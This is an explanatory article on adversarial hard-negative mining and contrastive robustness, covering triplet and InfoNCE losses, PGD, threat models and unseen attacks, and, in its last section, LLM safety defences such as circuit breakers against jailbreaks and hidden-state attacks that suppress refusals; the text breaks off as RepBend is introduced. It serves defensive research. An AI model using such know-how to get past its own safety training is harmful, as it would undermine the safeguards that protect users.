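# Adversarial hard-negative mining in representation learning and robustness to unseen attacks

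## Hard negatives, contrastive training and unseen attacks

Adversarial hard-negative mining is a technique for training machine-learning models that work by comparison, such as face recognisers, text-search systems and some safety-trained chatbots. During training, an optimiser attacks the model by searching for examples that the model wrongly places close together, and the training then pushes those examples apart. Some researchers use the technique to make models more accurate. Others use it to make models harder to fool, but a real attacker may use a different attack from the one used in training.

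An image classifier trained to withstand small changes to pixel values may face a different kind of attack, such as computer-generated fog adjusted until the classifier errs. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) created attacks using fog, snow and warping, and advised other researchers to use them only for testing. Language models raise the same problem. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) trained chat models against an attack on the models' internal activations, then tested them on, among other things, attacks that work through the text of the prompt. This raises the questions of whether training against the first attack also protects against the second, and whether the attack-made negatives add any protection beyond what the rest of the training gives.

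### Representations and two losses

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers on the way to an output, and any such list is a *representation* of the input. In a face recogniser, the representation is itself the output. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network that maps each photograph of a face to 128 numbers, none of which has to mean anything by itself. The numbers are scaled so that every face lies on a sphere of radius 1, so the squared distance between two faces runs from 0 for identical representations to 4 for opposite ones. The system decides whether two photographs show the same person by comparing that distance with a threshold.

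Contrastive training shapes these distances. It takes an example, the *anchor*, a *positive* that should lie close to it, and one or more *negatives* that should lie far away. With labelled faces, the positive is another picture of the same person and a negative is a picture of someone else. Without labels, practitioners usually make the positive by cropping or recolouring the anchor image, and treat every other image in the batch as a negative.

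The *triplet loss* scores one anchor, one positive and one negative at a time:

$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big)$$

Here $a$, $p$ and $n$ are the representations of the anchor, the positive and the negative, $d$ is a distance, and $m$ is the margin by which the negative's distance from the anchor must exceed the positive's. FaceNet uses a margin of 0.2. If the positive is at squared distance 0.4, a negative at 1.6 gives 0.4 − 1.6 + 0.2, which is below zero, so the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from the triplet. A negative at 0.5 gives a loss of 0.1, and one at 0.3, closer than the positive, gives 0.3. Many possible triplets have zero loss, but, as Schroff and colleagues point out, they still have to be passed through the network.

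*InfoNCE* compares the positive with many negatives at once. It comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who used it, among other things, to train a model that predicts upcoming stretches of speech. Qi and Shah (2022), in *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, a survey, give the form now common for images. With a single positive it reads:

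$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(a,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(a,p)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s(a,n_j)/\tau}}$$

The function $s$ measures similarity, usually as the cosine of the angle between two representations (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite). The $n_1, \dots, n_K$ are the $K$ negatives, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that sets how much differences in similarity matter. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the similarities into shares that add up to one. The positive's share is the model's estimated probability that the positive is the correct match among the candidates, and the loss is small when that share is close to one.

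Suppose the positive has similarity 0.8, two negatives have 0.1 and 0.2, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.5. The three exponentials are about 4.95, 1.22 and 1.49, so the positive holds 65% of the total and the loss is about 0.44. Raising only the second negative's similarity, to 0.7, increases the loss to about 0.73 and that negative's share of the softmax from about 19% to 40%. The derivative of the loss with respect to a negative's similarity is that negative's share divided by $\tau$, so the hard negative's gradient roughly doubles, while the gradient for the easy one shrinks as its share drops from 16% to 12%. A lower temperature exaggerates both effects. At 0.1, the same change raises the loss from about 0.003 to 0.31, and nearly all of the gradient on the negatives goes to the hard one.

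The two losses treat this negative differently. On the unit sphere, a cosine similarity of 0.7 is a squared distance of 0.6. With the positive at a squared distance of 0.4 and a margin of 0.2, the triplet loss reaches zero at exactly that point. The negative's contribution to InfoNCE weakens as it moves away but has no such cut-off.

The choice of negatives can change what a model learns. Van den Oord and colleagues varied the source of the negatives and measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify individual speech sounds from the learned representation. Accuracy was 57.3% when the negatives came from other recordings by a mix of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. Plausibly, the model can recognize a negative from a different speaker by voice alone, and so solve its training task without learning much about speech sounds. The gap nearly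 vanished when the anchor's own recording could also supply negatives (64.6% for mixed speakers, 65.5% for the same speaker). This fits the explanation, because those negatives share the anchor's voice.

### Hard negatives and false negatives

A *hard negative* is a negative that the current model places close to the anchor. A negative that is hard now may become easy as the model changes, so the search has to continue throughout training. Searching the entire training set at every step is infeasible, so Schroff and colleagues searched only within each batch, which held around 1,800 faces in most of their experiments. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026), a paper on the robustness of condensed training sets, shortens the representations with a random projection, then uses an approximate search to keep the $k$ most similar items from other classes. Mining is now very widespread, and *CORA*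 (2026), a paper on searching audio by text, calls it foundational to contrastive learning.

Without labels, a practitioner cannot restrict the search to other classes. Ordinary hard-negative sampling instead draws each candidate $n$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta s(a,n)}$, where the practitioner chooses $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the draws concentrate on the anchor's nearest neighbours. With two candidates at similarities 0.1 and 0.7, for example, the nearer one gets 77% of the draws at $\beta = 2$. The method adds almost no computation because calculating the loss already requires those similarities.

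The anchor's nearest neighbours often belong to its own class. A *false negative* is an example that the training treats as a negative although it belongs with the anchor. In a batch of 256 images from ten equally common classes, about 25 of the 255 supposed negatives belong to the anchor's class, so about a tenth of the examples that uniform sampling pushes away from the anchor should stay close to it. Hard sampling makes this worse because even a moderately good model already places these images near the anchor, which gives them larger weights. One remedy is to guess how common the anchor's class is and subtract the estimated contribution of same-class examples from the loss.

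Labels help but do not fully solve the problem. Schroff and colleagues warn that mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate a search for the most extreme cases. They also found that picking the hardest negatives early in training could make the network collapse, giving the same output for every face. In a collapsed network all distances are zero, so every triplet has a loss of exactly $m$. A triplet whose negative lies closer than its positive has a loss greater than $m$, so collapse lowers the loss when training uses only such triplets. Schroff and colleagues therefore preferred *semi-hard* negatives, which lie farther away than the positive but still inside the margin, like the one at 0.5 in the example above.

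All these methods select from existing examples. An *adversarial hard negative* is instead created by an optimised attack on the model, which alters an image or an internal state until the model confuses it with something it should distinguish it from. Simko and colleagues wanted such examples because a safety-trained chat model mostly refuses plain harmful requests, so its activations on those requests reveal little about its state when it complies. An attack can produce that state. Their hard negatives are representations of harmful content that closely resemble representations of harmless content.

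The false-negative problem remains here in a different form. If the alteration is small enough, a true negative stays a true negative, however close to the anchor the attack brings it. But an example that was a false negative before the alteration is still one afterward. When the attack alters an internal state instead of a photograph, a person also cannot look at the result and tell what it now depicts.

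The word "adversarial" in a method's name does not show that the method was meant as a defence. In *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, Ho and Vasconcelos (2020) used attacks on images to produce harder positives and negatives, but they state explicitly that their goal was better representations, not robustness to attack. Qi and Shah begin their survey by correcting the same misunderstanding.

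### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

*Adversarial training* in the broad sense means training on inputs or hidden states altered to raise the model's loss, with or without any contrastive comparison. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

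Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, $L$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The attacker changes the input by $\delta$, which must come from the set $S$ of allowed changes. For images, a standard choice of $S$ is all changes that alter each pixel by at most a budget $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8$ on a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel at 120 can take any value from 112 to 128. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed inputs that the attack finds.

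*Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, is the usual way to approximate the inner maximum. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The method is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss, which raises the loss itself. After some number of steps, training updates the weights on the altered image, then starts a new attack on the next batch. A one-step version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes less compute but is a weaker attack.

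If the inner maximum were exact, a loss close to zero would guarantee that no change in $S$ could fool the model on that data, whatever algorithm the attacker used. PGD only approximates this maximum, because the loss function has many peaks and the attack may stop on a low one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients will find much worse cases than PGD does, but conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist. The conjecture is reasonable, but it covers only changes in $S$, which does not include fog.

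The same scheme works without labels if a contrastive loss replaces $L$. In the first version that Qi and Shah describe, the attack changes the anchor to make it as dissimilar as possible from its positive. This creates a harder positive pair rather than a harder negative, although a single attack, such as Ho and Vasconcelos's, can target both.

### Threat models, and five ways an attack can be new

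A *threat model* specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds the amount of computation an attacker can use. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attackers by knowledge: white-box attackers know everything about the system, black-box attackers can at most send queries and read the answers, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Any robustness score also has to be reported with its threat model. For a classifier, the usual score is *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs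 it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. For a chatbot, it is more often the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wants, according to a stated judge.

Kang and colleagues define an unforeseen attack as one unknown to the designer of the defence which leaves the true label as it was, so fog too thick for a person to see through does not count. In published tests "unknown" is mostly a convention, as the researchers know the test attacks perfectly well and simply keep them out of training. An attack can be new to the training in at least five ways:

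1. *New settings of the same attack.* The attacker runs PGD with more steps, another step size or more random starts, inside the same budget. A model that fails here probably trained against an attack too weak to find errors that were there all along.
2. *A new algorithm under the same threat model.* The permitted changes stay the same, and the attacker searches for them differently, for instance by querying the model where the training attack used gradients. The conjecture about PGD covers part of this case, the part where the new algorithm also relies on gradients.
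3. *A larger budget.* The kind of change stays the same and its size grows, say from 8 to 16 per pixel.
4. *A different kind of change.* The attack comes from another *attack family*: fog after training on pixel noise, or prompt text after training on hidden states.
5. *An attack designed against the finished defence.* Such an *adaptive attack* starts from how the defence works and goes for its likely weak spot.

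Only some of these failures disprove what was claimed for a defence. If the claim is that a model withstands changes up to a Euclidean length of 1.5, a better attack algorithm that succeeds at 1.4 disproves it. An attack that succeeds at length 3, or by adding fog, falls outside the claim. Carlini and colleagues insist on this distinction, though they consider the second kind of result useful because it shows that the defence may be of limited practical use. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model may care little about whether an attack fell within the original claim.

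The effects of an attack's size and kind are also hard to separate, because pixel noise and warping have no common unit. Kang and colleagues show that one model trained on pixel changes of limited Euclidean length appears well defended against slight warping but does badly against strong warping. Testing at a single strength could have supported either conclusion. They therefore test each attack at six sizes and judge its strength by how well models trained directly against it resist it.

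Adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested, are the most demanding. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without them to be "of very limited utility", because existing attacks and their default settings were tuned on older defences. Their standard example is gradient masking, where a defence leaves the model's errors in place but makes the gradients useless for finding them. PGD then fails and the model looks robust until an attacker switches to queries or another loss function. NIST classifies adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, which fits the knowledge they require, but an off-the-shelf attack with default settings is not adaptive even if the attacker has access to the weights.

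One test can be new in several of these respects at once, and some kinds of change include others. Simko and colleagues' tests include embedding attacks, which alter the vectors that a language model computes from its input text. Every text corresponds to some sequence of these vectors, so a prompt attack is a restricted embedding attack, and a model that withstood every embedding change would also withstand every prompt. Similarly, pixel noise includes fog if the noise can change many pixels by a large amount. That relationship is not useful, however, because a limit on pixel changes loose enough to allow fog would also let an attacker replace a dog with a cat.

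## How adversarial hard negatives are generated for images and embeddings

An attack can turn an easy negative into a hard one without any search through the data. For example, suppose the margin is 0.5, the positive is at distance 0.4 from the anchor and the negative is at distance 1.2. The triplet loss is max(0, 0.4 − 1.2 + 0.5), which is zero, so the network learns nothing from these three images. If an attack alters the negative's pixels slightly and moves its representation to distance 0.6, the loss becomes 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.3, and the next training step pushes the altered negative away again.

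Researchers generate adversarial hard negatives during training in several ways. Some methods alter pixels and others alter representations directly, with different limits on the change. Some well-known methods alter an image until the network confuses it with other images, but then use it as a positive rather than a negative.

### Attacks on the pixels of unlabelled images

The method of Ho and Vasconcelos is the closest of the pixel attacks to hard-negative mining proper. It starts from one randomly cropped or recoloured view of each image in a batch, $x_1, \dots, x_B$, and looks for small changes $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_B$ that together maximise

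$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} -\log \frac{e^{s(x_i,\; x_i+\delta_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{B} e^{s(x_i,\; x_k+\delta_k)/\tau}}$$

where $s(x, y)$ is the similarity between the representations of $x$ and $y$, $\tau$ is the temperature, and a budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of each change. Every unaltered view $x_i$ takes a turn as the anchor. Its own altered copy is the positive, and the altered copies of all the other images are the negatives. In a batch of 256, each altered image is therefore a positive for one anchor and a negative for 255. The loss rises when an altered image becomes less similar to its original, and also when it becomes more similar to any other image in the batch.

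A single step of the fast gradient sign method performs the maximisation. Before the attack, each image is identical to its copy. If $s$ is cosine similarity, their similarity is therefore at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero, so the direction of the step comes entirely from the terms that compare the image with the negatives. The attack moves each image towards the other images in the batch, and the positive pair becomes harder as a side effect.

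Training then minimises the sum of the ordinary contrastive loss on two random views of each image and the loss above, computed with the altered copies. Because clean and altered images have different statistics, Ho and Vasconcelos send the altered images through separate batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations using the mean and variance of the batch.

The attack pulls most strongly towards the images that the network already represents as most similar, so it can worsen the false-negative problem. For example, it can bring two photographs of dogs closer together before training pushes them apart.

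*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) introduces RoCL (robust contrastive learning), a method for training attack-resistant networks without labels. RoCL takes two random views of an image, $x$ and $x'$, and runs several steps of PGD on $x$, with a limit on how far each pixel may change. The attack raises the contrastive loss, in which $x'$ is the positive and views of other images are the negatives, so that the network mistakes the altered view $\tilde{x}$ for a different image.

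RoCL then uses $\tilde{x}$ as a positive. Writing the anchor first, the positives second and the set of negatives $\mathcal{N}$ third, its training loss is

$$L\big(x, \{x', \tilde{x}\}, \mathcal{N}\big) + \lambda\, L\big(\tilde{x}, \{x'\}, \mathcal{N}\big)$$

where $\lambda$ weights the second term. The first term draws the altered view back towards the image it came from. It does so rather weakly, because with two positives the loss adds their exponentials together and the closer one dominates. If $x'$ has similarity 0.8 to the anchor, $\tilde{x}$ has 0.2 and the temperature is 0.5, the exponentials are about 4.95 and 1.49. The gradient on the attacked view's similarity is then only about 30% of the gradient on the other's.

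The second term compensates for this by using the attacked view as the anchor, with $x'$ as its only positive. The loss also pushes the attacked view away from the images it has come to resemble. So RoCL does train on hard anchor–negative pairs, but in these pairs the attacked view is the anchor and the negatives are ordinary views of other images.

Other researchers have varied the target of the attack. Qi and Shah review one method that alters both views of the image. Another alters the original image before any cropping or recolouring, to defend against attacks on original inputs.

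### Identity confusion and asymmetric InfoNCE

Using an attacked image as a positive can make two parts of the contrastive loss conflict. Suppose an attack on a photograph of a frog moves its representation next to that of a truck. The loss pushes the frog away from the truck, since they are different images, but also pulls it towards its own attacked copy, which is now beside the truck. Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, call this *identity confusion*. The attacked copy is correctly treated as a positive because it still shows a frog, but pulling the clean image towards it causes harm.

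Yu and colleagues keep the usual attack, which raises the contrastive loss within a limit on each pixel, and change the loss that the network then minimises. For an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ and negatives $n_1, \dots, n_N$, it reads

$$L = -\log \frac{\lambda^{p}\, e^{s_c(a,p)/\tau}}{\lambda^{p}\, e^{s_c(a,p)/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{N} \lambda^{n}_k\, e^{s_c(a,n_k)/\tau}}$$

The weights $\lambda^p$ and $\lambda^n_k$ set how much each pair counts, and $s_c$ is a similarity that can move one member of a pair more than the other. With all weights at 1 and an ordinary similarity, the loss is InfoNCE.

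Their first use of the formula makes the attacked image an *inferior positive*. They split the similarity into two halves:

$$s_c(a,p) = c\, s(a, \bar{p}) + (1-c)\, s(\bar{a}, p)$$

A bar over a representation means that training sends no gradient through it. The coefficient $c$ doesn't change the value of the similarity, because both halves have the same value. It only controls how much each representation moves. If $a$ is the clean image and $p$ its attacked copy, $c = 0.5$ moves both representations equally, while $c = 0$ moves only the copy's. Yu and colleagues found that any value below 0.5 gave a reasonable improvement.

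They also let $c$ rise during training. As the network becomes more robust, the attack moves images less far, and an attacked copy becomes more like any other altered view. With $d$ as the current distance between an image and its attacked copy, they set

$$c = c_{\min} + (0.5 - c_{\min})\,\frac{d_{\max} - d}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

Here $d_{\max}$ is the average distance during a warm-up period, and the researcher chooses $c_{\min}$ and $d_{\min}$. For example, with $c_{\min} = 0.2$, $d_{\max} = 1.0$ and $d_{\min} = 0.4$, a distance of 0.7 gives $c = 0.35$.

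The second use of the attacked image is as a *hard negative* for other images. The attacked frog is still a positive for the clean frog, but it is a very close negative when the truck is the anchor. Yu and colleagues give each negative a weight that grows with its similarity to the anchor, $w_k = e^{s(a,n_k)/\tau}$. At a temperature of 0.5, a negative with similarity 0.7 counts 3.3 times as much in the unweighted sum as one with similarity 0.1. Multiplying by $w_k$ squares that ratio, to about 11. A successful attack brings its image closer to others and so raises its weight, which means no separate rule is needed to pick out the attacked images. The weight falls as training separates them.

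These weights also fall on false negatives. The correction that Yu and colleagues adopt starts by treating the data as a mixture. If a share $\rho$ of all images belongs to the anchor's class, then

$$p(x) = \rho\, p^{+}(x) + (1-\rho)\, p^{-}(x)$$

where $p^{+}$ is the distribution of images from that class and $p^{-}$ the distribution of true negatives. Solving for $p^{-}$ gives a way to estimate the contribution of the true negatives without knowing which images they are. With $M$ positives $p_1, \dots, p_M$, the sum over negatives in the loss becomes

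$$\frac{1}{1-\rho}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k\, e^{s(a,n_k)/\tau} \;-\; \frac{N\rho}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s(a,p_j)/\tau}\Big)$$

In a simple example of the correction, the weights $w_k$ are all 1, the exponentials of ten negatives add up to 30, the one positive has an exponential of 4.95, and the class share $\rho$ is 0.1. On average one of the ten is a false negative, and the best available estimate of its contribution is the positive's 4.95. Subtracting this leaves 25.05, and dividing by 0.9 scales the remainder back up to ten negatives, at about 27.8. Without labels, the researcher also has to choose $\rho$.

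When the similarity weights are applied again, the correction looks too small for the false negatives closest to the anchor, which need it most. Yu and colleagues weight the negatives but give the positives a weight of 1, and they leave other choices to later work. A false negative as close as the positive in the example then adds 4.95², or about 24.5, to the sum, while the subtraction still removes only 4.95. The positives used for the estimate also include attacked copies, which may lie far from the anchor and lower the estimate further. The correction can reduce the number of same-class images that the loss effectively pushes away, but there is little assurance that it does so for the closest ones.

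The two uses can be combined in one loss. Yu and colleagues applied them to RoCL and a later method of the same kind, and reported gains over both.

### Negatives learned directly as vectors

All the attacks so far work on pixels, so each negative comes from an image. *AdCo* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead learns the negatives directly, as vectors of length 1 in the representation space. Training adjusts these vectors in the same way as the network weights, but to raise the InfoNCE loss rather than lower it.

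The gradient for these vectors is simple. In a batch of $B$ anchors $a_1, \dots, a_B$, let $p_{ik}$ be the softmax share that negative $n_k$ holds for anchor $a_i$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial n_k} = \frac{1}{B\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_{ik}\, a_i$$

The method moves each negative towards a weighted mix of the anchors, then scales it back to length 1. If a negative has a weight of 0.4 for one anchor and 0.1 for another, the first anchor pulls it four times as strongly. As the negative moves closer to an anchor, its weight for that anchor grows, which strengthens the pull at the next step.

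The shares for each anchor add up to one, so the nearest negative gets a larger share when the anchor has few negatives nearby than when it has many, and the anchor pulls that negative towards itself. According to Hu and colleagues, this leads the negatives to cover sparse regions that the current set has missed.

Hu and colleagues designed AdCo for efficiency. An earlier method, MoCo, keeps a queue of representations from past batches as negatives and replaces only the oldest at each step, so much of the queue lags behind the changing network. AdCo updates all its negatives at once. After ten passes through ImageNet, a linear classifier trained on AdCo's representations reached 44.4% accuracy, almost five points more than with an improved version of MoCo. After 800 passes, it reached 75.7%. Hu and colleagues note that no theory guarantees that the alternating updates converge, though in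 practice they converged well enough.

The method also adds little computation, because the formula above uses similarities that the loss already requires. A pixel attack needs at least one more forward and backward pass through the network for every batch. Qi and Shah suggest that this extra computation may explain why most researchers have tested pixel attacks only on small, low-resolution images.

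AdCo was designed to learn better features for later tasks such as classification, not to improve robustness. As Qi and Shah point out, it does not train the network to resist attacks on individual images. Only a negative's length is constrained, so it can move to a point that no image's embedding would reach, even if the image were altered. Pushing anchors away from such a point may improve the features, but it does not directly limit how far changing an image's pixels can move its embedding.

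Qi and Shah also describe implicit feature modification, a related method with a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. It adds $\varepsilon a$ to each negative's representation and subtracts $\varepsilon a$ from the positive's, where $a$ is the anchor's representation. If the anchor has length 1, this raises every negative's similarity by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the positive's by the same amount. With a positive at 0.8, negatives at 0.1 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the similarities become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3, and the loss rises from about 0.44 to 0.60. The method moves each negative towards one particular anchor and stores nothing for the next batch.

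### Attacked triplets and embedding collapse

Researchers in metric learning, FaceNet's field, usually call representations embeddings. They normally work with class labels and often use the triplet loss, where they can choose which member of the triplet to attack.

Finding the exact worst case would require altering all the images at once, because each image appears in many triplets and its best alteration depends on all of them. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) judged that this would take too much computation, so they attacked each triplet separately, altering one member at a time. For training, they altered the positive. They left the negatives alone because negatives that come too close to the anchor can make training unstable, so their defense uses adversarial positives rather than adversarial hard negatives.

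Their tests of ordinary training showed that some defence was needed. With a triplet-trained model, the nearest neighbour of a bird photograph belonged to the same species 59.3% of the time. A five-step PGD attack reduced this figure, called recall@1, to 4.0%.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training*, attack the anchor instead. The positive is the clean version of the same image. When there are more than two classes, the negative is an unaltered image from the class that the attacked anchor now appears to belong to, so the attack helps to select the negative.

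Attacking the negative, or all three members together, produces the hardest triplets but also the greatest risk of *embedding collapse*, in which the network maps every image to the same point. In the triplet at the start of this section, a stronger attack might bring the negative to distance 0.1. The loss would then be 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8, above the 0.5 that a collapsed network gets on every triplet. If attacks make most triplets this hard, the network can lower its loss by collapsing. FaceNet reports collapse with unaltered images, but attacks make the problem worse because a collapsed network is also perfectly stable, giving the same output however the pixels change.

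Collapse depends on the loss as well as on the examples. *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues, 2020) derives why the hardest negatives make triplet training fail and shows that a modified loss can use them. However, the paper covers hard examples in general. Researchers who build defences with the standard triplet loss have mostly limited the attack instead.

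Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, do this by setting a target. They define the *hardness* of a triplet as

$$H = d(a,p) - d(a,n)$$

which runs from −2 to 2 on the unit sphere. The triplet in the example starts at 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 and reaches −0.2 after the first attack. Zhou and Patel alter the anchor, the positive and the negative together, each within a pixel limit of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, to minimise

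$$\max\big(0,\; H_{\text{target}} - \tilde{H}\big)^2$$

where $\tilde{H}$ is the hardness after the change. Until the triplet reaches the target, each PGD step has the same direction as a step that raises the triplet loss directly. Once it gets there, the gradient vanishes and the attack stops. With a target of −0.25, the attack could stop with the positive at 0.5 and the negative at 0.75, for a loss of 0.25. A triplet that is already harder than the target stays as it is.

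This puts ordinary and adversarial training on one scale. A target equal to the triplet's current hardness gives ordinary training, and a target of 2 gives the full attack. For intermediate targets, Zhou and Patel first took the hardness of other, unaltered triplets. Training on random triplets with semi-hard targets succeeded. The network collapsed when they used the next harder sampling rule for the targets, although this raised the average target hardness at the start of training only from −0.126 to −0.085.

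The next experiments used fixed targets, with a margin of 0.2 and eight PGD steps on the bird photographs. The robustness score combines the results of ten attacks on the embedding, and a higher score means greater robustness.

| Target hardness | Recall@1 on clean images | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack in training | 55.7% | 6.2 |
| −0.2 | 37.8% | 31.2 |
| −0.1 | 36.8% | 33.8 |
| 0 | 0.8% | 29.7 |
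| Rising as the loss falls | 38.0% | 32.4 |

When the target is 0, the attack brings the negative as close to the anchor as the positive, and the network collapses. Recall falls to 0.8%, and any two images have a cosine similarity of 1.000. Yet the network's robustness score is almost as high as the working models' scores. This is because one of the ten attacks measures how far an altered image moves in the embedding, and a collapsed network scores perfectly because the image doesn't move at all. A robustness score for an embedding therefore means little unless accuracy on clean images is reported too.

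The last row of the table uses a target that changes during training. Zhou and Patel reasoned that strong attacks early on would stop the network from learning a good embedding, while weak attacks later would add little robustness. *Hardness-Aware Deep Metric Learning (2019)* had used similar reasoning to improve ordinary embeddings, synthesising harder examples in the embedding space as the average loss fell. With the settings that Zhou and Patel chose, their rule reduces to

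$$H_{\text{target}} = -\min(m, \ell)$$

where $m$ is the margin and $\ell$ is the loss at the previous training step. With a margin of 0.5, a previous loss of 0.3 sets the target at −0.3. If the loss later falls to 0.1, the target rises to −0.1. The target can approach zero, where collapse threatens, only if the network is coping well.

In practice, Zhou and Patel observed that the loss settled at around half the margin, which they attributed to the difficulty of the optimisation. The rule itself may explain much of this, because when the attack hits its target, the new loss is the margin minus the previous loss, and the two are equal at half the margin. That would make the changing target behave much like a fixed target of −0.1 late in training, which is consistent with the small gap between those two rows. Zhou and Patel also acknowledge that the good recall comes largely from how they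 sampled the triplets before the attack.

Tian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, object that limiting hardness avoids collapse but reduces robustness. They also argue that altering all three members of a triplet at once makes the attack weaker than it looks. Suppose the three lie on a line with the anchor in the middle, and the attack has to raise the hardness by 0.6. If only the anchor moves, towards the negative, it has to move 0.3. If only the positive and the negative move, each also has to move 0.3. If all three move, each has to move only 0.15, so the network trains on smaller shifts of each image and learns to resist only those.

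Their method therefore attacks the anchors in one batch and the positives and negatives together in the next. The attack on positives and negatives stops when a measure that gives more weight to the images nearest the anchor reaches zero. This measure replaces plain hardness because a collapse shows up in average hardness only after it has happened. Tian and colleagues also drop the movement test from their robustness score because, they argue, a small shift in the embedding does not necessarily mean robustness. On the bird photographs, their model matched the 34.9% recall of Zhou and Patel's strongest version and beat it by 51.6 to 47.2 on the revised robustness score, with half as many attack steps in training.

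## How adversarial hard negatives are generated inside language models

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can only swap one token for another and can't change it slightly, as they could a pixel in a photograph, so gradient methods are awkward to use. A hidden-state attack leaves the text unchanged and alters the numbers that the model computes from the tokens, which can change by any amount.

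The model first turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers then updates the vectors:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + T_l(h_{l-1})$$

Here $h_0$ holds the vectors for the input text, $T_l$ is the computation in layer $l$, and $h_l$ is the *hidden state* after that layer. Each layer adds its result to what it received, so a change at an early layer carries through to the later ones. Llama 3 8B, the model used in most of the triplet defence experiments, has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

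### Why plain harmful requests make weak examples

When a safety-trained model reads a plain harmful request, its hidden states reveal little about the states it has when it complies. Adding a harmful answer after the request does not fully solve this, because the request alone can put the model into a state that leads to a refusal. Training that changes only such states may not change the ones produced by a successful *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets past the safety training.

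Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, solved this problem by deleting the harmful requests from some training examples and keeping the harmful answers, so the model processed each answer without the request that would have triggered a refusal. On Llama 3 8B, adding these examples cut the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%, as measured by a classifier model, and the score on a test of general chat ability fell only from 8.1 to 8.0. They did not try this on their other model, Mistral 7B, because it has no trained refusal mechanism to get around.

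Simko and colleagues use an attack for the same purpose. The text stays whole, and a change to the hidden states suppresses the refusal.

### Circuit breakers and RepBend

The triplet defence builds on the losses of two earlier defences. All three defences compare a frozen copy of the original model with the copy being trained. For a benign text, $b$ is the hidden state in the frozen copy and $b'$ is the hidden state in the copy being trained. For a harmful text, these states are $u$ and $u'$.

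The first defence is the *circuit breakers* method of Zou and colleagues. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{CB}} = c_b\,\lVert b' - b\rVert_2 + c_u \max\big(0,\ \cos(u', u)\big)$$

The first term keeps benign states where they were, and the second pushes each harmful state away from its old direction. When training starts, $u'$ equals $u$ and the cosine is 1. The second term reaches zero and stops pushing once the two states are perpendicular. The later layers can turn the old state into a harmful answer, but they should be much less able to do so with a perpendicular one. Under attack, a model trained this way often begins a harmful answer and then drifts into meaningless text.

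For Llama 3 8B, the weight $c_u$ falls from 10 to 5 during training while $c_b$ rises from 0 to 5, so the early steps mostly disrupt harmful states and the later ones also protect benign ones. Zou and colleagues apply the loss at layers 10 and 20 for 150 steps, which takes 20 minutes on one A100 GPU. They also tried pushing harmful states towards random directions. Two versions of this failed to converge on Llama 3 8B, and a third left the average attack success rate at 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

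Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, introduced the second defence, *RepBend*, which has a four-term loss:

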